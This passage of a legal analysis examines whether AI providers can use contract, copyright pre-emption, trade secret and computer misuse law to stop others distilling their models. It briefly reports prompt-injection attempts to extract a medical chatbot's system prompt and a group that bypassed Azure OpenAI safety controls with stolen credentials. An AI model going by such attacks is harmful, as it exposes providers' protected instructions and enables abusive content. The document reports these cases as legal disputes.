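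In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about copyright information because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but the claim for breach of the licences survived. The judge paused the case and let the programmers appeal on whether the law requires identical copies. The 2024 ruling didn't decide whether an open-source licence follows code into a model trained on it, let alone into a student model trained on that model's answers.

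### Enforcing a teacher's terms without a copyright

Welte could sue Sitecom, although he had never dealt with the company, because he held rights in the code it distributed. A GPL author can sue anyone who distributes copies in breach of the licence, however far they are from the original download. A provider without a copyright can rely only on its contracts, so if a thousand strangers download a customer's student model, the provider has a contract claim against only the customer.

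Courts can grant injunctions in contract cases too. Software Freedom Conservancy is asking for specific performance, an order that makes someone do what a contract requires. A provider could ask a court to stop its customer from using or distributing a student she trained in breach of the terms. American courts usually grant such orders only when money wouldn't be an adequate remedy. A provider might meet that test by arguing that nobody can reliably calculate its losses from a competing model.

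Third-party beneficiary claims let outsiders enforce a contract, but only against someone who agreed to it. If Software Freedom Conservancy wins, Vizio's customers will be able to enforce duties that Vizio accepted. Similarly, a victim of fraud might try to enforce a provider's acceptable-use terms against the customer who committed it. She would have to show that protecting people like her was a motivating purpose of the contract, and the provider could block her claim by stating in its terms that outsiders can't enforce them.

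The doctrine could be more useful to a developer whose licence has a flow-down clause, as OpenRAIL does. In the earlier example of an OpenRAIL model that may not give medical advice, suppose the company that distils it puts the ban in its contract with a hospital. The teacher's developer has no contract with the hospital. But if the hospital uses the student for medical advice, the developer could argue that the ban was partly for its own benefit and that it should be able to enforce that contract. This argument doesn't depend on copyright in the student or in the answers used to train it.

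A contractual restriction needs every distributor to pass it on. If Ben removes the GPL notice from the router's software, Carla still needs Ann's permission to distribute copies. But a hospital whose contract leaves out the ban hasn't agreed to follow it.

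## Whom a contractual ban on training binds

A contractual ban on using a teacher model's answers to train other models binds the customers who accepted it and hardly anyone else. The provider usually has no copyright in the answers, so someone who downloads them without ever dealing with the provider can train on them without breaking any promise. American courts disagree about whether a provider can enforce such a ban even against its own customers. As of early December 2026, there was no credible public report of a major developer suing anyone for distilling its model.

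### How customers accept the terms

A contract needs agreement, which companies seek online in different ways. Henderson and Lemley explain that the Ninth Circuit enforces "clickwrap" agreements, where the user has to click to accept the terms, but not "browsewrap" agreements, where the terms are somewhere on the site and the company treats every visitor as having agreed to them. A "sign-in wrap", which falls between the two, is a notice near the sign-in button saying that anyone who uses the service is subject to the terms. Most courts want this notice to be easy to see.

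Most providers meet this standard easily. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, Anthropic made users accept its terms to create an account, Meta required a click before anyone could download Llama from its official source, and ChatGPT used a sign-in wrap. But people often re-upload open-weight models to pages that don't show the terms, and someone who downloads a model there has not agreed to them.

Terms of service don't necessarily cover everything an account holder does. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that scraped public pages from Facebook and Instagram. Anyone could read those pages without logging in, so Meta's terms for account holders didn't govern the scraping. The same reasoning would protect someone who collects chatbot answers that users have posted on a public forum.

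A distiller who opens accounts under false names has still accepted the terms and is bound by them, though the provider will have more trouble finding her. If a company tells its contractors to open the accounts, ordinary agency law may bind the company too.

### Where the contract stops

In case 1 of the running example, the customer generates 50,000 answers and trains a student model on them herself, breaking the ban she accepted. If she then sells the student to another company, that company has a contract with her but not with the provider.

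In case 2 she posts the answers and a stranger trains on them. The provider has no claim for breach of contract against the stranger, even if the stranger knows where the answers came from, because knowing about someone else's promise doesn't bind you to it. The position changes if the stranger has an account with the same provider, although she might still not be in breach under OpenAI's narrow definition of "Output".

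In Case 3, the second developer sends prompts to a student model and trains on its answers. Any terms she accepted are those of the student's developer, who may have imposed none.

Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions that bind whoever holds a product, which lawyers call covenants "running with" the software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such restrictions could work for a model's answers. The earlier restrictions were attached to a particular object or piece of software, whereas OpenAI disclaims ownership of the text it returns and attaches no terms to it.

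### Trying to reach the downloader

A provider could require customers to attach its training ban to any answers they publish. This flow-down clause would bind only downloaders who agreed to the ban, so a line of text on the dataset's page might be no better than a browsewrap. Requiring a click to accept the ban before downloading would be much stronger. But one person could accept the ban, break it and upload a copy without the click, and everyone who used that copy would be free of the ban. The provider would also have to show that it can enforce a contract between its customer and the downloader, the kind of third-party claim that a jury is due to consider in the *Vizio* case.

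Suing the customer who posted the answers is simpler, provided that posting them was a breach. Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies generally didn't restrict sharing, and thought that even a customer who ran queries on a rival's behalf would probably not break the terms. Anthropic's current terms, however, forbid customers from helping a third party do what the customers themselves may not do. If the customer is a student, a judgment against her does little to stop a well-funded company from using her dataset.

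The provider might instead sue the downloader for inducing the customer's breach. Inducing a breach is a tort, so the provider doesn't need a contract with the downloader. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). The defendant must have known of a valid contract between the plaintiff and someone else and intentionally induced a breach or disruption of it that caused damage. X, the social media company, alleged that Bright Data sold tools that helped customers access X's platform in ways X's terms prohibited, and the judge let that part of the claim proceed.

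A company that pays an account holder to collect 50,000 answers for its student model fits this test well. A business that sells access to a provider's model through accounts it knows to be fake might also fit. A downloader who finds the dataset a year after the customer posted it does not, because she did not induce anyone to breach a contract. In case 3, there may be no breach to induce if the student model's developer is free to let people use the model's answers as they like.

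Another possibility is unjust enrichment, a claim that the defendant should give up a benefit it gained unfairly. Reddit has brought this claim against Anthropic for scraping its site, based on allegations that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing. The downloader in case 2 did neither of those things.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Henderson and Lemley call AI terms of use a "mirage". In their view, developers probably own neither their models' outputs nor their weights, so they have to rely on contracts, which don't bind third parties. Even between the parties, federal copyright law may displace the contract claim, and courts may refuse to enforce some terms because they restrict competition. They also doubt that laws against computer misuse and breaking digital locks will make up for these weaknesses. They conclude that legislatures should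 ban harmful uses and that developers should rely more on technical measures.

They think some terms are weaker than others. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, which have little to do with copying. A training ban controls what people do with text, as copyright does, but the provider has no copyright in the text. Public policy also supports the impersonation ban more than the training ban, because hardly anyone wants to protect fraud, whereas the law generally encourages competition.

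To show how an acceptable-use term might survive, they imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to answer real people on social media as part of a disinformation campaign. OpenAI sues the group's leaders for breach of contract. The claim looks like a copyright claim because the group copied and displayed text, which OpenAI doesn't own. But OpenAI can argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation, and would otherwise not mind the copying. Midjourney once threatened to pursue users who infringed other people's intellectual property. A contract claim based on that term would be less likely to survive because it would be very close to a copyright claim.

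This ranking is a problem for anyone who wants restrictions to survive distillation. Courts are more likely to reject training bans, which cover the making of a student, than acceptable-use terms, which usually govern use of the teacher and don't mention the student.

Henderson and Lemley also object that training bans are inconsistent with AI companies' own claims of fair use. A court might well dislike this inconsistency, but it is less obviously a legal defence, since people often promise not to do things the law would otherwise allow.

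### Pre-emption

US copyright law can override a contract in two ways. One is express pre-emption, under section 301 of the Copyright Act. Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage Restrictions on Content?* explains that a contract claim fails if the material is of a type the Act covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A claim usually survives if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

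Conflict pre-emption is looser. It applies when enforcing a state-law right, including one created by contract, would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

A provider can't avoid either kind of pre-emption by pointing out that nobody owns its model's answers. Many courts hold that pre-emption extends to material that copyright covers as a category but doesn't protect, such as facts. They reason that Congress deliberately left such material free, and that without pre-emption companies could restrict it by contract.

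In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an appeals court enforced ProCD's ban on commercial use of its telephone listings. It rejected Zeidenberg's defence that copyright law pre-empted the ban, because copyright binds everyone, while the licence bound only people who had accepted it. On this view, agreement is the extra element that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim, so contract claims almost always survive pre-emption. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question take this approach. According to Henderson and Lemley, however, the judge never ruled on conflict pre-emption, even though the parties had argued it.

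Much like Zeidenberg, a customer who breaks a training ban has taken text that copyright doesn't protect, under terms that limited its use, and used it to build a competing product. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce the ban against the customer.

**ML Genius v. Google (2022).** Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, so people no longer needed to visit Genius. Genius didn't own the songs, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The site's terms barred users from copying, modifying, selling or distributing its content. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Genius was trying to control copying and derivative use, as a copyright owner does, and that the Copyright Act pre-empted its claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal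 in 2023.

Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation. A provider could answer that Genius had banned copying itself, while most AI companies let customers copy, publish and sell the answers and forbid only one way of using them. The provider could add that training a student model doesn't infringe an author's exclusive rights, because the student usually isn't a derivative work of the answers. Under *MDY v. Blizzard*, that prevents the provider from treating a breach of the ban as copyright infringement, but it would help the provider argue that the ban isn't pre-empted, because a promise about something outside copyright is not equivalent to a copyright. The weak point in this argument is that training does involve copying the answers, and Perkins Coie describes the Second Circuit as taking a restrictive view of what counts as an extra element. In a later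 case, a court within that circuit held that the Copyright Act pre-empted a licence term against reverse engineering.

Bright Data scraped posts and other public data from X and sold them, although X's terms prohibited scraping, reproducing and selling what people saw on the service. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. He dismissed the claims about copying and selling under conflict pre-emption, holding that they conflicted with federal copyright law. He reasoned that X didn't own its users' posts, so its terms interfered with the users' right to decide who could copy them. He also found that the terms prevented fair uses and restricted the use of facts that copyright law leaves to the public.

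X tried again with a new complaint, and in November 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California still refused to allow the copying claims. It did let X pursue claims about how Bright Data had gained access, including through fake accounts. The judge compared X to a historian whose book collects facts and quotations from other people. If a second historian copies only those, the first has no remedy for the copying, though she might have one if the second broke in to read the manuscript.

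That distinction could make the wording of a training ban important. Anthropic forbids customers from accessing its services to build a competing product, while OpenAI restricts what they do with the output. After *X Corp.*, a claim that someone lied to get access looks safer than a claim about what they did with the text. But a judge could decide that a rule against accessing a service for a particular purpose is really a rule about using the text. Bright Data had also allegedly dodged blocks and rate limits, which a customer who pays for an ordinary account and asks ordinary questions has not done.

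X also argued that its terms served other purposes, such as protecting privacy and keeping data away from bad actors. The judge replied that X wasn't suing over any of those things and would allow the copying "so long as it gets paid". A provider that defended its training ban on safety grounds would also face the question of whether safety was its real reason. Its defence would be stronger than X's if it refused to sell permission to distil at any price, but would be weakened if the ban also covered harmless student models, such as one that only does arithmetic.

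Rub (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, welcomes the use of conflict pre-emption and says it let the judge avoid many Ninth Circuit decisions that had rejected express pre-emption of contract claims. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it binds no other judge. An appeal now looks unlikely, because X and Bright Data told the court in June 2025 that they had settled in principle, as MLex reported in *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025).

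### Reddit v. Anthropic

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for allegedly scraping users' posts to train Claude. Reddit's claims included breach of its user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that several claims weren't "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025).

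Judge Trina Thompson disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) reports that she found an extra element in every claim. On the contract claim, she held that Reddit's limit on scraping for commercial use created duties that go beyond copyright.

This is the most useful recent ruling for a provider that wants to enforce a training ban, because it concerns both AI training and terms that users accept online. It comes from the same federal district as *X Corp.*, where judges have now reached different results on similar facts. But the judge decided only which court should hear the case. Reddit (2026) distinguished in its own motion between "complete" pre-emption, which can move a case to federal court, and ordinary pre-emption, which is a defence to the claim. Anthropic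 can therefore probably raise the ordinary defence in the state court.

If Anthropic defeats Reddit's contract claim on pre-emption grounds, it will have helped create a precedent that distillers can use against Anthropic's own terms.

### The case for holding customers to the ban

A provider's best argument is that a training ban places little burden on anyone who didn't agree to it. Judge Alsup objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that changed the rights of the public at large. X's terms covered posts that people had already published. A model's answers, by contrast, don't exist until a customer asks for them, and the provider pays for the computing that produces them. The contract binds only the customer, so strangers remain free to use any answers they come across. This limit hurts the provider in case 2, but it is also a reason to enforce the contract in case 1.

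The argument is stronger still when the customer is a business that negotiated its agreement. The judge said the *X Corp.* ruling did not concern an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. A large company that accepts a training ban in return for a discount has made that kind of contract. It would be strange to let the company keep the discount and ignore the ban.

Henderson and Lemley's objections are more convincing when applied to the millions of individuals who clicked through standard terms, particularly where all the leading providers impose similar ones. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce a ban against both businesses and individuals. In New York and California, a provider has a reasonable chance of enforcing it against a business but a poor chance against an individual. The outcome may depend on the state, so it is sensible for AI companies to reconsider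 which state's law and courts their terms specify, as Perkins Coie suggests.

### Ryanair and the European approach

European law treats the absence of an intellectual property right differently. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website for comparing flights and took the data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on the EU's Database Directive, which overrides some contract terms that interfere with the normal use of a protected database.

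In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that the rules apply only to databases that the directive protects. If neither copyright nor the EU's special database right covered Ryanair's data, the directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting how the data was used by contract, and the validity of the terms would depend on national law. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore have more freedom to restrict use by contract than the owner of a protected one.

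*Ryanair* would presumably also apply to a collection of model-written answers that nobody owns. The directive's limits on contracts would then not cover the collection, so a customer challenging a training ban in Europe would need another objection, such as national rules on unfair standard terms. In the United States, by contrast, a customer can argue that the ban is invalid because the provider is claiming control over text it doesn't own. In both places, the ban does not bind a downloader who accepted no terms.

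The EU stops contracts from overriding some copyright exceptions, including one that lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining. The United States has no clear statutory rule of this kind, as Hansen, Xu and Samberg point out in *Contractual Override*, a study of how licences limit libraries and researchers. But the EU's mining exception applies to protected works, so by the logic of *Ryanair*, a university might be unable to use it against a ban on training on unprotected answers.

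### Competition law and copyright misuse

A company can generally choose its customers. When LinkedIn tried to stop the analytics firm hiQ from scraping public profiles, hiQ argued that the refusal broke antitrust law, but a federal court rejected that argument in 2020. An AI provider could likewise close a rival's account with little antitrust risk.

A company takes on more antitrust risk when it serves a customer only if she promises not to compete. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 case in which a court let an antitrust claim go ahead against LinkedIn, which had allegedly given better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. A training ban is a similar bargain, and a distiller sued for breach could argue that the court shouldn't enforce it.

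She would struggle to show harm to competition as a whole if the provider were small or if she could easily use another teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the training of competing models, so switching between them wouldn't help her much. But she could use an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, whose licence lets anyone distil it. Her argument weakens as those models improve.

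Copyright misuse is a separate defence. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence forbade the licensee to develop competing software for 99 years, and an appeals court refused to let the owner enforce its copyright. Another court ruled the same way against a company that licensed its telephone-switching software only for use with its own equipment. The defence probably wouldn't help a distiller directly, because it applies to copyright claims and a provider would be suing for breach of contract. If a provider established copyright in its outputs and sued for infringement, however, the distiller could raise misuse.

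Distillers might also say that they are only reverse engineering the teacher, which trade secret law allows. Courts are split on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley aren't sure that training on a model's answers is reverse engineering in the usual sense, since the student's developer learns how the teacher behaves but not how it works inside.

### What a provider could win

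Closing the account is the easiest remedy and needs no court. It can hurt a customer who depends on the service. Hansen and colleagues cite a report that publishers have cut off a whole university over one reader's alleged misuse. A distiller who already has her 50,000 answers loses much less, and she may be able to open a new account under another name.

Damages require proof of loss. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes Judge Alsup's statement of California law that "breach of contract without damage is not actionable". X later overcame this obstacle by alleging that scrapers forced it to buy 10 to 20 per cent more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for its API. Neither theory fits a provider whose customer paid the normal price for 50,000 answers, because the provider was paid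 for the API and its servers handled the kind of use they were built for.

The provider's real loss would be the business that the student took away, which is hard to measure. Suppose the student is free to download and 10,000 companies use it. Some would have paid for the teacher, some would have used a different open-weight model, and some would have bought nothing. If the provider sold licences to distil, their price would be a clearer basis for damages, and it is the kind of measure a court accepted in *Artifex*. Liability caps may reduce the award. Anthropic's cap has no exception for breaches of its training ban, while OpenAI's business terms favour OpenAI more.

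An injunction would be more useful to most providers, because it could stop the customer from using or distributing the student. A dispute over legal data may show what remedies courts will grant. Fastcase licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi in 2021. According to Proskauer (2025), Fastcase alleges that Alexi breached the licence by training a commercial AI research product on the data. LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase wants damages, Alexi's profits, a permanent injunction and the destruction of the trained data and model weights. Alexi denies any breach.

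If a court ordered Alexi to destroy its weights for breach of contract, providers would have a precedent for seeking the same order against a customer who trained a student model. The comparison is imperfect because Fastcase and Alexi had a specific agreement about a specific database.

### Why the bans remain untested

Developers have publicly accused others of distillation many times since Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, but none of these accusations appears to have led to a lawsuit. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using networks of fake accounts to copy Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described this as a breach of its terms and called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers.

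By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In June, Anthropic made similar accusations against Alibaba and asked the US government for help, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had accused its Chinese competitors of breaking its terms but not of anything "definitively illegal".

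The closest case so far is *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in February 2025. According to Rutgers, the suit alleges that Pathway, a Canadian company, extracted information from OpenEvidence's AI system using a "prompt injection attack" (inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions). The suit includes a contract claim but relies mainly on trade secret law.

Part of the reason for this restraint is practical, since the accused companies are in China and an American judgment against them might be hard to collect. Henderson and Lemley also suggest that a developer could lose more by suing than it would gain. Developers train on material scraped from websites whose terms often forbid it, so they benefit if courts hold that copyright law pre-empts such terms. A developer that sued over its own training ban would have to argue the opposite. The threat of a lawsuit may also be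 more useful to developers than a ruling, since it already deters cautious projects such as LLM-jp.

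## Trade secret and computer misuse claims

A provider may have a claim over how someone obtained its model's answers, even if it has no copyright in them and no contract with the person who trained on them. Trade secret law covers secrets taken by improper means, and computer misuse law covers access to a system without permission. Neither is much use against a customer who opens an account in her own name, pays for 50,000 answers and trains a student model on them. Both claims are stronger if she used a false identity or someone else's credentials, but even then the provider might win without getting any remedy that affects the student model.

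### Whether answers on public sale can be secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it isn't generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must also show misappropriation, which usually means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it with reason to know that someone else had acquired it that way. A teacher model's weights comfortably qualify as a secret, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a 2026 Beck Reed Riden article by the litigator Sarah Tishler. But black-box distillation doesn't take the weights, so the provider has to identify a trade secret in the model's answers.

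Secrecy is the main obstacle to a trade secret claim. Sokhansanj (*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026) points out that ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account. Some answers may be unique, but the provider still gives each one to a customer who is usually free to publish it.

Economic value is also doubtful, because it has to come from secrecy, and an explanation of long division is just as useful for training if a thousand other people have read it.

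Providers have a stronger case on reasonable protection, at least at first sight. Written Description (2025), a blog on intellectual property, says that courts give great deference to passwords and to terms that restrict what users can do with a technology. But it adds that some courts have found no reasonable protection where a company released plainly visible software features without a confidentiality provision. A training ban has the same weakness, because it limits how customers may use answers but doesn't require them to keep the answers confidential.

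The Act's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage. A customer who pays for answers under her own name has done none of these. A customer who uses a false identity has made a misrepresentation, but that doesn't make the information she obtains a secret if it wasn't one already.

A provider could instead argue that the secret is the teacher's learned behaviour, which a distiller extracts through the answers. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes this view. This argument avoids the objection that the answers are public, but the distiller never learns the teacher's weights, and the provider shows the behaviour to every customer. Legal Layer also accepts that no court protects a competitor's general ability to be good at something.

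A trade secret claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained information that customers aren't supposed to see, such as the teacher's full hidden reasoning or the probabilities it computes for each word. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July 2026. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of an engineer who leaves an AI company knowing which prompts best draw out its model's abilities and uses them to run a rival's distillation. Those prompts could be a trade secret even if the model's answers are not.

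### Reverse engineering and the training ban

Trade secret law normally allows reverse engineering. Someone can buy a rival's product, take it apart and use whatever secrets she finds, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". A distiller can argue that querying a model is also reverse engineering. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy considers generative models highly vulnerable to reverse engineering, although she thinks restrictive terms of use can supplement trade secret protection.

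Legal Layer argues that a customer loses the freedom to reverse engineer when she knowingly breaks a training ban. That freedom belongs to people who hold a product without restrictions, whereas an API customer never possesses the model and receives its answers subject to conditions. Courts have also enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, as a federal appeals court did in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

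The obvious objection is that this turns a breach of contract into a trade secret claim, although Congress chose to protect reverse engineering. Legal Layer concedes that a court could treat the case as one about contract alone. I think the objection is stronger than that concession suggests. *Bowers* allowed a company to recover for a broken promise but didn't hold that the breach was misappropriation. The Act mentions breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to train a rival model isn't a promise to keep anything secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal trial court in California held that a licence's ban on reverse engineering didn't make reverse engineering an improper means under state law. No published decision applies either view to distillation, and Tishler considers the effect of a training ban an open question.

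This problem doesn't arise if the distiller used false accounts, because misrepresentation is improper whatever the contract says. The provider would still have to identify a secret that the distiller obtained.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly allows people to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty limits them. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that the directive's recital 16 lets contracts restrict reverse engineering, but sees no obvious reason to treat questions put to a public AI service differently from the study of other products. A distiller could argue from the directive's wording that a contract can restrict only the study of products that aren't available to the public. Jenkins also doubts that answers accessible to thousands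 of users could be secret.

### Compulife v. Newman

The best American precedent for a provider involves Compulife, which sold access to a database of life insurance rates and ran a website where anyone could get free quotes. A competitor's bot took millions of these quotes over four days. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues (2024), who represented one of the defendants, stressed that the website didn't limit the number of quotes or ask visitors to accept any terms.

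In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Compulife's database could be a trade secret even though each quote in it was public. Compulife had given the world permission to take as many quotes as a human could, but a robot could take far more. After a second trial, Brasher (2024), writing for the same court, upheld the finding of misappropriation. The court relied on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to discover a secret process. The flight was legal, but it was still an improper way to get around reasonable precautions. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the Compulife case.

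A provider could compare a teacher model's answers to Compulife's insurance quotes. Each answer is public, but millions of them gathered by a program may reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. Beck Reed Riden says one could easily see a court accepting this argument.

But Compulife already had a database, and each quote the bot scraped was a piece of it. A teacher model has no comparable store of finished answers, and 50,000 of its answers are not pieces of its weights. The 2024 opinion also relied on the defendants having copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work, which Sokhansanj gives as one reason the case doesn't seem to extend to distillation.

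Another difference is that Compulife built its website for people, whereas a provider sells API access so that programs can send large numbers of prompts. A customer who pays for a million answers hasn't exceeded her permission just because no human could have typed that many questions. The comparison works better against someone who spreads requests over many accounts to avoid volume limits.

### OpenEvidence's three lawsuits

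OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued three competitors in 2025, alleging that they had improperly gained access to it. The suit against Pathway Medical concerned the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida and tried dozens of times to get the chatbot to reveal how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

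A system prompt is a better candidate for a trade secret than an ordinary answer, because the company keeps it from users. According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged access to any non-public information, and that entering prompts into a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

The court never decided who was right. Doximity, one of the other defendants, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit while keeping the right to bring it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) says OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Soon afterwards, OpenEvidence settled its suit against the third competitor, Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

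OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claim against Doximity and relied on computer misuse, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 a judge let those claims and Doximity's counterclaims proceed (何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). The companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence (Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). OpenEvidence may have dropped the trade secret claim for tactical reasons, but lawyers had found it the most novel and least certain of the claims. Even if that claim had succeeded, it would have been of limited use to other providers, since a distiller can train a student without seeing the teacher's system prompt.

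### Computer misuse after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer misuse law, forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. Some courts used to think that breaking a website's terms could violate the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system whatever his motive. A customer who breaks a ban on training with a model's outputs is in much the same position, since the provider lets her send prompts and receive answers and objects only to what she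 does with the answers.

In Van Buren, the Court expressly left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract. A provider could therefore write a term that withdraws access from anyone who intends to train a competing model. But that would again make authorisation depend on the customer's purpose, an approach the Court rejected.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's scraping of LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in probably wasn't access without authorisation, even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop. The court ruled for hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The same reasoning protects the downloader in case 2. It helps API users less, because the provider requires an account.

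False accounts weakened hiQ's position too, because its contractors had used them to view pages behind LinkedIn's login. When the parties settled in December 2022, hiQ agreed to a judgment accepting that this could make it liable under the Act. An agreed judgment isn't a precedent, but this one suggests which facts a provider should look for.

A provider also has a better claim if it has already cut the distiller off. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop and had tried to block it. Breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. Sokhansanj likewise thinks that using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to get round a block could violate the Act. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld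 the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A provider might use it against someone who evades its account checks or manipulates the model into revealing hidden text, but it would have to identify a copyrighted work behind the barrier. The model's answers usually aren't copyrighted works, and the weights probably aren't either. The provider's software is, but a distiller who receives only answers can argue that she never accessed the code. The law fits better when the barrier protects text written by the provider's staff, which might include a long system prompt.

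### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in Virginia for misusing a hosted model, a step providers rarely take. It later called the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used credentials stolen from customers to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safety controls and sold access to others, who generated harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

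Microsoft's claims included computer misuse, circumvention of technical protection and racketeering. It asked for damages and an injunction, and the court quickly let it seize a website the group relied on.

The stolen credentials made this case much easier for Microsoft than one about distillation. The group's members had no right to enter through those accounts, unlike customers who break a promise about how to use their own, so *Van Buren* was little help to them. Microsoft also didn't need to show that it owned the images or that anyone had trained a model on them. A distiller would be open to the same computer misuse claim if she used stolen credentials, but not if she paid for her own account.

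Seizing the website disrupted the group's access to the service, but it couldn't remove images that users had already saved. The same would be true of answers a distiller had saved.

### Stopping a student built on a secret

Computer misuse law gives a provider little control over a student model that has already been trained. A court can order the distiller to stay away from the provider's service, but the student can run without it. The provider can recover its losses, which may include the cost of investigating the intrusion, if they reach $5,000 in a year. But in *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, and losing customers to a cheaper student doesn't fit that description well.

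Trade secret remedies are broader. A US court can forbid actual or threatened use of a secret, including its use in a product, or in exceptional circumstances allow the use to continue in return for a royalty. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), an appeals court upheld a ban on importing railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with a stolen process. The ban did not require the wheels to infringe a patent or copyright. But the same court later held that the International Trade Commission (ITC), which issues such bans, has no power over data sent electronically, so a foreign developer could put a student model's weights online without facing an import ban.

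American courts often limit an injunction to the time the defendant would have needed to develop the product honestly. In AI that might be only months, and the case could easily take longer than the head start it was meant to remove.

### Later recipients of the student

Trade secret law can bind people who have never dealt with the owner. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, someone is liable for using a secret if she knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a person who had obtained it improperly. A provider could therefore write to the downloader in case 2 and explain where her dataset came from. If the dataset contained a trade secret, the letter could make her continued use unlawful, though it would have no effect under contract law.

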